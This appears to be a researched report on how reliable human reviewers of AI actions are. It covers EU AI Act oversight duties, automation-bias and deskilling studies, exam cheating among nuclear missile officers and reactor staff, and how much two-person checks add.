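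The number of errors the licensing system prevents is hard to estimate, because every US operator needs a licence and there is no unlicensed group for comparison. Employers also run much of the process. A utility can write and grade its own written exams, although the NRC must approve the questions first. A utility short of operators has a reason to want its candidates to pass, and the candidates have reasons to cheat.

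### What EU law requires of people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act covers parts of the chain, but in far less detail. It divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use them at work.

Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not require anyone to show that a particular overseer can do these things.

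According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to oversee them. Including authority is useful because a well-trained reviewer who is not allowed to refuse anything lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. But the article sets no syllabus, exam, minimum score or date for retesting, so deployers decide for themselves what is necessary unless a regulator or court disagrees.

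Article 4 applies more widely, to AI systems in general, but the EU weakened it in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. That argument is reasonable for an office where people use AI to draft emails, but weaker for someone who approves payments or deletions, because Article 4 may be the only one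 of these three provisions that applies to them.

Most of the stronger requirements are not yet in force. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, with the softer wording since 27 July 2026. Under the new timetable on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

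An EU benefits office does not yet have to comply with Article 26 of the AI Act when it chooses who checks an AI system's recommendations. An ordinary coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to a developer who approves its commands.

The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts this duty on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides whether the reviewer gets 20 requests an hour or 200. A regulator would also struggle to establish whether a reviewer had "remained aware" when they made a bad approval.

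### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

German law has a role that comes much closer to certified approval of AI actions, and it involves almost exactly the kind of sign-off used for coding agents. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. The supervisor can work remotely, and must be able to switch off the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If a lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre, and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve only if the data are good enough for a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone.

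The ordinance that put the law into practice in 2022 required supervisors to hold a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as automotive or electrical engineering. The manufacturer must offer training in how the vehicle works and in the supervisor's tasks. An engineer probably understands better than most people why a sensor fails, but a degree is weak evidence that someone will notice a cyclist at the edge of a camera image. A more direct test would show candidates proposed manoeuvres, some unsafe, and count how many unsafe ones they rejected.

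No recognised certificate appears to exist for approving AI actions in general. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a related qualification in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in auditing AI. Both are for people who manage or inspect AI systems, and neither measures how often a candidate would refuse a dangerous command.

Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified to oversee AI as a question the field still has to answer. Approving a shell command, an insurance denial and a cancer diagnosis require different knowledge, so a single certificate for all three could test little beyond general facts about AI. Separate certificates would be more informative, but somebody would first have to analyse each job as closely as nuclear plants analyse theirs.

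### Whether training protects against wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether physicians who have been taught how AI fails still accept its mistakes. The 44 physicians, recruited from medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

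Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps in each answer.

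The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. On the most likely diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore.

The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases in the flawed group had a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors would have been about 28 points.

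The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected in a published reply that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result may not be specific to AI. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a respected colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis. To isolate automation bias, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human source. The trial also had no group working without advice, so part of the gap may exist because correct recommendations helped the other physicians.

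An earlier experiment supports the objection. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and other researchers gave 265 physicians advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate regardless of the label, even among radiologists, who rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI.

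What a course should teach depends on whether physicians trust machines too much or trust advice too much in general, though the harm to the patient is the same either way. If they defer to the machine's authority, lessons on how AI fails might help. If they accept plausible wrong answers from any source, reviewers need enough knowledge of the subject to spot the errors, and the habit of checking. The radiologists' results suggest that scepticism about AI is not enough.

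Older experiments in other fields suggest that some kinds of training help, but only partly. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people who had learned about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no better at noticing problems when the computer gave no alert. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Students who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail, but even they did not check everything they should have. Practising on bad requests may therefore help reviewers more than a lecture about them.

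Training reviewers to distrust AI can also go too far. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it evidently didn't use much of its good advice. A course that taught them only to distrust AI could have made this worse, so an exam for reviewers should measure the false refusal rate as well as the catch rate.

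### Exam day and ordinary days

An exam measures what people can do when they try hard. Psychologists call this maximum performance and distinguish it from typical performance, which is what people do day to day. In 1988, Paul Sackett and colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a short, announced test with their speed during normal work. The two were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on an ordinary shift. Like people taking a certification exam, the cashiers in the test knew they were being measured, were told to do their best, and had to keep it up only briefly.

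Examiners also cannot easily make dangerous requests as rare in a reviewer's exam as they are at work. To show with 95% confidence that a candidate catches at least 90% of dangerous requests, an examiner needs 29 dangerous requests, and the candidate has to refuse every one. If 1% of the requests are dangerous, the exam needs 2,900 requests in total, which would take almost 13 hours at 16 seconds each, the pace of the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues. If half are dangerous, the exam needs only 58 requests and takes about 15 minutes.

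Any practical exam will look more like the short version. People refuse more readily when they expect danger, so the reviewer in the earlier example, who adjusts their threshold to how common danger is, would catch about 90% of dangerous requests in this exam and 30% at work, while being equally skilled and honest in both.

Reactor operators face a milder version of this, since anyone tested in a simulator expects something to fail. The NRC's standard requalification programme partly compensates by having supervisors or training staff systematically observe and evaluate operators, including their actions in real abnormal events. But operators who can see an observer may also behave as they would in an exam.

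Some bad approvals have causes that no exam can test for. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in bulk were qualified physicians, and many could presumably have judged the claims correctly if they had opened the files. Their qualifications gave each signature legal weight but did nothing about the lack of time to read. A certificate can similarly make a careless approval look more trustworthy than it is, particularly to people who see only the reviewer's name and title in a log.

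### Losing skill after the exam

Using AI may also make reviewers less able to judge an AI's work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial described by Sánchez, this raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

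In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

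The researchers suggested that relying on AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient.

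Another result from the study strengthens this objection. In the later period, doctors who had AI found adenomas in about 25% of colonoscopies, still below the 28.4% they had managed without it. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, AI should have raised the rate. Some of the fall therefore probably came from a heavier workload or from patients with fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time to erode a skill built over thousands of procedures, although attention could slip faster than skill.

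A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
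|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI taught the less experienced doctors a lasting skill or took one away.

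However, the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The two studies also used different measures. Much of the benefit of AI in the trial described by Sánchez came from finding more adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and the Norwegian measure would miss most of any decline in finding those.

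The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and it concerns a visual skill. Approving commands depends more on knowledge and reasoning, which could decay at a different rate. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem extends to people who use AI agents. They cite an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that operators get less practice as machines do more but still have to step in when the machines fail. They add that beginners who use agents from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced reviewers could lose. They base their argument on earlier research and did not measure how much worse reviewers become at refusing dangerous actions.

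If they are right, requiring a minimum number of shifts would not keep reviewers competent. A reactor operator on shift practises the skill that the licence covers. A developer who approves hundreds of commands a week practises approving, but may not have written a shell command or traced a script by hand in months. To preserve those skills, an employer would have to set aside time for work without the agent and retest people on it.

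## Exam pressure and cheating

Retesting reveals lost skill only if people take the tests honestly. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nuclear missile launch officers shared exam answers for about two years. Their job and the job of approving AI actions are both uneventful, so managers learn little about anyone's competence by watching an ordinary day and are tempted to rely on exam scores.

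### What happened at Malmstrom

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), a launch officer took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and practised in a launch simulator. The tests covered launch codes, how to operate the missiles and how to respond to a launch order. The pass mark was 90%, so an officer could miss three questions out of 30 and still pass.

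Investigators discovered the cheating while investigating drug use by Air Force officers, when they found test material on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom. Four officers were at the centre of a network that shared answers in text messages and photographs, one of which showed a classified answer. The messages were sent from November 2011 to November 2013.

The Air Force announced the cheating in January 2014 and at first implicated 34 officers. By the end of the month, it had implicated 92 of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* (2014) reports that about 40 of the 92 were suspected of cheating, and that the others had probably known about it and kept quiet.

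The number of officers under investigation eventually reached 100. Lieutenant General James Holmes, who came from the Air Force's training command, reviewed 88 of the cases, substantiated 79 and cleared nine officers. Some of the 79 officers in the substantiated cases knew about the cheating but did not take part. The Air Force's criminal investigators kept nine other cases, eight of which involved mishandled classified information.

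By February 2015, sixteen officers had lost pay and received a reprimand, according to Lowther. Most of the others received milder administrative penalties, and four cases were still open. The Air Force also removed nine of the base's leaders, and the commander of the missile wing resigned. None of these leaders had taken part in the cheating, but their superiors judged that they should have known what their crews were doing.

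### How the tests came to reward hiding weakness

Most of the officers could pass without cheating. After the news broke, about 500 launch officers at all three missile bases took the test again, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they averaged 95.5% and only 22 failed. But many believed their careers depended on scoring 100%. In NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades*, a lieutenant at another base said his superiors treated anyone who scored 90% as a D student.

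Few people could have met that standard for long without cheating. An officer with a 95.5% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 30-question test about 96% of the time but get a perfect score only 25% of the time. That officer would get perfect scores on all three tests in a month about once every five years, while an officer who was texted the answers could do so every month. Officers typically spent four years in the job.

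The same arithmetic makes the retest hard to interpret. If all 500 officers had been equally knowledgeable and the test had 30 questions, chance alone would have produced about 22 failures. The officers who failed may have been no worse than many of those who passed. A single test of this length cannot reliably distinguish people who know 95% of the material from those who know 97%, yet commanders used such differences to compare officers.

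Commanders relied on exam scores because they had little else to judge launch officers by. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, explains that a launch officer who did everything right produced no visible result, so supervisors noticed only mistakes. High scores also helped a unit look ready for its next inspection. Managers of people who review AI actions face a similar problem with approval logs.

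The monthly tests were originally part of training. Officers qualified for 12 months at a time, and the tests in between were meant to keep their knowledge fresh and show what they needed to practise. If a wrong answer showed that an officer misunderstood a launch procedure, an instructor could teach it again. Once a wrong answer could keep an officer from being promoted, officers had a reason to hide the gaps the tests were meant to find. When officers texted each other answers, instructors saw perfect scores and could not tell what to reteach.

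Holmes' investigators found other features of the tests that made cheating easier to justify. Officers worked underground in pairs but took the exams alone. New deputies got the same questions as their experienced commanders, which pressured the commanders to help them. Many officers considered the questions irrelevant to the job, and some said the exams rewarded finding minor details in manuals. Senior leaders took the tests as a group to check that the tests were fair, but crews thought the leaders were helping one another.

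Investigators also concluded that the missile force had never clearly taught its officers where legitimate help ended and cheating began. Some trainees had learned to expect help with tests before they reached their first base.

### Why colleagues stayed silent

At the Pentagon briefing, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that events could have gone very differently if one person had spoken up. Dozens of officers had the chance, but a junior officer who reported the cheating would alone have suffered for doing so, while the Air Force and honest colleagues benefited.

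Loyalty also made it harder to report cheating. Squadrons had many lieutenants and captains and very few officers of middle rank, so young officers trusted each other more than they trusted their commanders. They had also learned never to abandon a fellow airman. James told an audience in January 2014 that the officers she had met were seriously worried about turning in their peers. Officers who had ever accepted an answer would also have exposed their own cheating by reporting others.

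Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* also reports that 60.2% of officers surveyed for the investigation agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour, and another 10.4% declined to answer. Reporting cheating would seem pointless as well as risky to officers who thought their leaders already tolerated it.

Investigators nonetheless found no evidence that commanders knew about the cheating in this case. Both findings could be right, because "improper behaviour" can include a proctor's hint or a colleague's coaching, which a commander might have tolerated without knowing about the text messages. Officers who answered the survey after the scandal broke also had a reason to say their leaders had known.

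Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, put much of the blame on the four officers at the centre of the network and said the incident would probably not have happened without them. Their role explains how the answers spread, but not why so many colleagues wanted them or why nobody objected. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that they had more likely adopted existing habits than invented new ones.

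Wilson also said that the investigation had found no cheating at the other two missile bases. But the search there was much weaker than at Malmstrom, where investigators read messages on officers' phones. At the other bases, they held focus groups, and the command asked every crew member to disclose any knowledge of compromised tests. Officers who had kept quiet for years had little reason to confess. Former officers told NPR that people had also cheated at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Their accounts are not proof, but an investigation that depended on volunteers could easily have missed cheating there.

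### Reforms and whether they worked

The Air Force began by making the tests pass/fail and no longer recording individual scores. The pass mark stayed at 90%, so officers still had to know the material, but they no longer gained anything by raising a 97 to a 100. James thought that putting more supervisors in the exam rooms would not be enough, because it would have stopped the cheating without changing the reasons for it.

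By early 2015, according to Lowther, an extra monthly session in the launch simulator had replaced the monthly tests, and crews could make mistakes in it without being disqualified from duty. Wilson also planned to adopt the aircrew evaluation system, under which officers would have a fuller assessment about every 17 months, with written tests, a simulated emergency and observation during a real shift.

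Another proposal was a standard list of questions. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a file of up to 500 things that crew members must know. If everyone has the whole list, nobody gains by stealing it. But people can memorise the answers without understanding them, so a published list is better for testing facts that officers must recall exactly than for testing judgement.

Simulators make it harder to text someone the answer, since the crew has to act as events unfold. But crews can still warn each other about which emergency is coming. NPR reported that simulator performance would count for more in promotions, which could recreate the old pressure in the simulator. The extra practice sessions avoid this only if supervisors actually ignore mistakes made in them.

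Evidence that the reforms reduced cheating is thin. Lowther returned to the three bases after a year and interviewed more than 50 people. He found dramatic changes and reported that the Air Force had carried out or begun 98% of its improvement programme's recommendations. That figure does not show whether officers had become more honest or more skilled. Some of the people he interviewed were commanders with an interest in describing progress, and some airmen told him they were waiting to see whether the changes would last.

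Comparing cheating before and after the Air Force dropped the old monthly tests would also have been difficult, because detected cases were bound to fall once officers no longer took those tests. A better measure would have been an anonymous survey, repeated over several years, asking officers whether they had been warned about a simulator exercise in advance or felt able to admit a mistake.

### Two cases from nuclear power

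The Malmstrom scandal led to the discovery of another within weeks. At a US Navy training site in Charleston, South Carolina, experienced sailors taught students to run the reactors of submarines and aircraft carriers. These instructors had to pass a written exam before they could supervise a shift on the training reactor. Burns (2014), in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, reports that some had been cheating on the exam since at least 2007.

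Someone had taken a master file of exams and answers from a Navy computer. It contained all 600 answers to five versions of the exam, and sailors passed it around by personal email and on discs and memory sticks. Others told candidates which version they would get. The Navy made cheating easier by using the five versions in a predictable order and barely changing the questions after 2004, even though written rules required frequent changes.

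The Navy implicated 78 sailors. It expelled 34 from the service, suspended the punishment of two and exonerated 32. The other ten were still under criminal investigation in August 2014.

People at Charleston also failed to report cheating. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that 32 people on the training ship knew about the scheme, and seven of them said they had not reported it because they feared repercussions. The sailor who eventually reported it had hesitated because he thought the cheating was widespread.

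The Navy first said that a sailor had been offered the answers, recognised that this was wrong and reported it. According to the later investigation, he came forward because news reports about Malmstrom had made him worry about getting caught. Both motives may have played a part. If fear of discovery mattered, publicity about one case of cheating can help to expose others, and organisations that keep such cases quiet lose that benefit.

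Malmstrom's officers mostly cheated to raise their scores on a test they could have passed anyway. But at Charleston the exam decided whether a sailor qualified, so cheating could have put unqualified people in charge of a shift and of students' training. The accused sailors told Admiral John Richardson, who headed the Navy's reactor programme, that the work was stressful and they had seen little risk of being caught.

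At Three Mile Island, the employer was part of the problem. The plant's Unit 2 partially melted down in March 1979. According to an NRC record, the unit's operations supervisor asked a subordinate that year to answer some technical questions, then handed in the answers as his own work on a take-home requalification exam. The subordinate apparently did not know that the questions came from the exam.

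The company, Metropolitan Edison, discovered this in July 1979 and made him redo the assignment. It did not tell the NRC and later applied to renew his licence. In November 1984 a federal court convicted a former operations supervisor at Unit 2 over cheating on requalification tests. The NRC informed every other plant of the conviction in *Information Notice No. 85-69* (1985).

In a second case, in 1981, operators at the undamaged Unit 1, which the company wanted to restart, cheated on the NRC's own licensing exams. A licensing board reopened its hearings to examine the cheating and concluded in July 1982 that the integrity of the training and testing programme had failed, according to the NRC's *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating*. The board still resolved the issue in favour of restarting the reactor. In 1985 another ruling found that the training was now adequate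 and that the owner had responded properly to the cheating.

A company that trains and examines its own staff, and needs them at work, has little to gain by reporting one who cheats. The EU's AI Act leaves companies to judge their own overseers, and a company with too few reviewers and a queue of AI agents waiting for approval would have a reason to overlook a suspicious score.

### Using AI to cheat

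Professionals also use AI to cheat, even in training about AI. In February 2026, the Australian Financial Review reported that the accounting firm KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for using an AI tool to answer questions in mandatory training on AI. The firm said it had caught more than two dozen staff using AI to cheat on internal exams since July 2025.

Accountants were sharing answers long before that. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm EY $100 million after its auditors cheated on exams required for their licences, including the ethics exam. AI mainly makes cheating more private. The officers at Malmstrom needed someone to supply the answers, and each message left a witness and a record on another person's phone. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot needs no accomplice, so there may be nobody to report it.

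The number of people caught is a poor guide to how many cheat, and firms that look harder will find more cheating. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a large professional body based in London, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026. Its chief executive told the Financial Times that methods of cheating were outpacing the safeguards.

An exam for people who approve AI actions would be especially vulnerable to cheating, because the candidates use AI all day and a language model can probably answer most written questions about automation bias or dangerous commands. Allowing AI in the exam would be reasonable if reviewers may also use it at work, because the exam would then resemble the job. But an employer who wants to test the candidate's independent judgement would learn only how well the AI answers questions. If the same model also proposes the actions, the candidate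 could pass without being able to spot any of that model's mistakes.

### What cheating does to a certificate

A certificate is useful to the extent that competent people are more likely to earn one than others. Let q be the share of candidates who are competent, s the share of competent candidates who pass, and f the share of the others who pass. Then

probability that a certificate holder is competent = q × s / [q × s + (1 − q) × f].

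Suppose 80% of candidates are competent, and 95% of competent candidates pass the exam, as do 20% of incompetent ones. A certificate holder then has a 95% chance of being competent. If cheating raises the pass rate of incompetent candidates from 20% to 90%, that chance falls to 81%. A candidate picked at random has an 80% chance of being competent, so the certificate is then almost no evidence of competence.

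| Out of 1,000 candidates | Honest exam | With cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people who pass | 760 | 760 |
| Others who pass | 40 | 180 |
| Share of certificate holders who are competent | 95% | 81% |
| Competent people who fail | 40 | 40 |
| Others who fail | 160 | 20 |
| Share of failed candidates who are competent | 20% | 67% |

Cheating also makes failing the exam weaker evidence of incompetence. When nobody cheats, four out of five people who fail are not competent. With cheating, the share falls to one in three, because most of those who should have failed now pass. An employer who dismisses everyone who fails would then mostly be dismissing competent people who had a bad day and did not cheat.

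The damage depends on how many of the less competent candidates cheat. If half of them do, and 90% of those pass, a certificate holder has about an 87% chance of being competent. Cheating by competent people does far less harm to a pass/fail certificate, since nearly all of them would have passed anyway. But it makes any ranking by score unreliable, as at Malmstrom, where a perfect score might have reflected either excellent knowledge or help from someone else.

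A second test can make up for much of the loss if nobody has leaked it. Suppose everyone who passed the compromised exam then takes a simulator test with the original pass rates, 95% for competent people and 20% for the others. Of those who pass both, 95% are competent. This calculation optimistically assumes that results on the two tests are unrelated among people of the same competence, but it supports the Air Force's decision to rely more on simulators.

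### Whether the cheats could still do the job

The Air Force and the Navy both said safety had never been in danger. The Air Force had some evidence for this. The average retest score was in line with earlier averages, and Wilson said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. James pointed to outside inspections and other checks, and no officer could launch a missile alone.

The wing had also done well in inspections. It failed one in August 2013, but the Air Force attributed the failure to a security exercise rather than to the launch crews. When inspectors returned in October, they found no errors, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time, and in November the wing received an excellent rating for readiness.

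Those results are weaker evidence than they seem. The retest average combines three bases, so it does not show how the implicated officers did, and everyone who took the retest knew the Air Force was watching. The wing prepared for the October inspection with its reputation at stake. In the same week, the press reported that two launch officers at Malmstrom had broken the rules on closing a blast door.

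The inspections also missed the cheating, which went on throughout. *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014) reports that in April 2013 outside reviewers led by a retired general called the nuclear force professional and disciplined. They may have been right about the crews' technical skill, but they evidently did not detect that many crew members were hiding gaps in their knowledge, and a force that hides errors on a test may also hide errors on duty.

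If officers who copied answers were as good at the job as officers who learned the material, the exam was measuring something the job did not require, as many of the officers believed. In that case cheating did little harm to safety, but even honest perfect scores were not evidence of competence, and the Air Force had judged careers on them for years. If the exam did measure necessary knowledge, some of the officers who cheated presumably lacked part of it.

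None of the investigations at Malmstrom, Charleston or Three Mile Island compared the operational decisions of people who cheated with those of people who did not. The absence of an accident is weak evidence that the cheaters performed well, because serious errors in these jobs are rare and other safeguards can catch them. The Air Force could have made a rough comparison in the simulators where all its launch officers trained, by testing the officers it had caught cheating and honest colleagues of similar experience on emergencies that neither group had seen.

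An employer of AI reviewers could do this more easily, because reviewers make real decisions all day while launch officers never launch. The employer could compare how many dangerous requests the two groups refuse.

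## Two-person checks and what a second reviewer adds

A two-person check requires two people to each approve or verify an action. Employers can use one when they cannot be sure that any single reviewer is rested, competent and honest. Banks use these checks for large payments, hospitals for dangerous drugs, and air forces for nuclear weapons.

Organisations adopt two-person checks to stop one person from doing something forbidden, such as stealing money or launching a missile, or to catch honest mistakes. A check can be very good at stopping a lone wrongdoer and still catch few mistakes.

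### The missile crews' two keys

One officer cannot launch a US Minuteman missile alone. Both officers in a crew have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another launch centre must also send the command.

The two-key safeguard against a lone launch hardly depends on attention. During a 24-hour shift, one officer is allowed to sleep as long as the blast door is shut. The sleeping officer still prevents a lone launch, because nobody is turning the second key, but cannot notice that the other officer has misread a message.

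The US Department of Defense's two-person rule requires each person to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The cheating at Malmstrom, which dozens of colleagues kept quiet about, raises doubts about whether every officer met that standard, but the keys worked whether or not they did. The absence of unauthorised launches is therefore no evidence that officers catch each other's errors, and only modest evidence that the keys prevent such launches, since nobody knows how many officers have been tempted to try.

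A mistake can get past a whole series of people. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and its crew flew them to Louisiana. The teams that fetched, moved, loaded and flew the missiles were all required to check them. A member of the bomber crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the unarmed ones. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half. The mistake also removed the two-person rule's protection against a lone wrongdoer, because nobody applies that rule to a missile they believe is harmless.

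Approval software gives weaker protection than the missile keys, even against a lone wrongdoer. A launch officer almost never turns a key, so a colleague who wanted an unauthorised launch would have to persuade them to do something extraordinary. A second reviewer of AI actions may approve dozens of requests a day, so an employee who has told an agent to pay money into the employee's own account only needs the reviewer to approve that request carelessly.

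### Joint, sequential and independent checks

Two people can check a request in several ways, and organisations use the same names for different arrangements. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) collected definitions from nuclear power, healthcare and other hazardous work and found little agreement among them.

In a joint check, two people examine the request together. Two developers might sit at one screen and discuss what `python3 setup.py` will do. Nuclear plants use a version called peer-checking, in which a colleague stands beside the worker before and during an action.

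In a sequential check, one person finishes before the other starts. The second person often sees the first one's decision, as when a developer reviews a proposed code change that a colleague has already approved.

An independent check requires the second person to decide without knowing what the first decided. The two people can work at the same time or one after the other, as long as the software hides each answer until both have responded.

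The timing of a check also matters. Watson and Sides distinguish checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal an error afterwards, which help only if somebody can still correct it. A colleague who reviews the log the next morning may find a badly written function in time to fix it, but would find a deleted database too late.

A poorly run two-person check can weaken better checks. Watson and Sides' firm reviewed the checks at a British nuclear operator and found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed that somebody else would spot any error, and some did not like to challenge someone who outranked them. Operators then came to take other safety-critical checks less seriously, including independent ones.

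### How much two reviewers should catch

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of these requests get past both reviewers, so together they catch 91%. Independence means that the second reviewer is as likely to catch a dangerous request the first one missed as any other.

The nuclear industry has a method for cases where that assumption fails. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) comes from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has five levels of dependence between two people or two tasks. In the table, N is the share of dangerous requests that each reviewer would miss alone.

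| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Both miss if N is 30% | Both miss if N is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 9% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 10% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 12% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 30% | 1% |

Under high dependence, the formula sets the second reviewer's miss rate for errors the first has missed halfway between N, the rate under independence, and 100%. With N at 30%, the second reviewer misses (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65% of what the first missed, so both miss 19.5%, about twice as many as two independent reviewers would. For excellent reviewers who miss only 1% each, high dependence makes a joint miss about fifty times as likely as independence does. Swain and Guttmann chose these levels largely by judgement, so the table is better for seeing how much dependence could matter than for predicting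 how a particular pair will do.

Two very weak reviewers would also still miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two independent reviewers with that catch rate would catch about 25%, or about 20% with high dependence between them. Reaching 90% would take 16 independent reviewers.

Adding a second reviewer catches more dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones, because either reviewer can stop a request. If each reviewer catches 70% of dangerous requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, two reviewers judging independently catch 91% and refuse almost 10%. Under the standard signal detection model, a single reviewer of the same ability who became strict enough to refuse almost 10% of harmless requests would catch about 81% of dangerous ones. A stricter single reviewer could therefore achieve roughly half of the pair's improvement.

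### Whether two people miss the same things

People may miss a visible target by chance or because something about it makes it easy to miss. A second reviewer will usually catch a request that the first missed by chance, but may well miss one that is hard to judge.

Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues tried to separate these causes by showing people the same displays twice (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024). Participants looked for a letter T among many Ls, and the repeats came in random order. In one condition, they missed 41% of targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the misses had been independent, they would have missed 15% both times. Across the conditions, the researchers estimated that 11% to 30% of misses came from something consistent about the display or how the person searched it, and the rest from chance.

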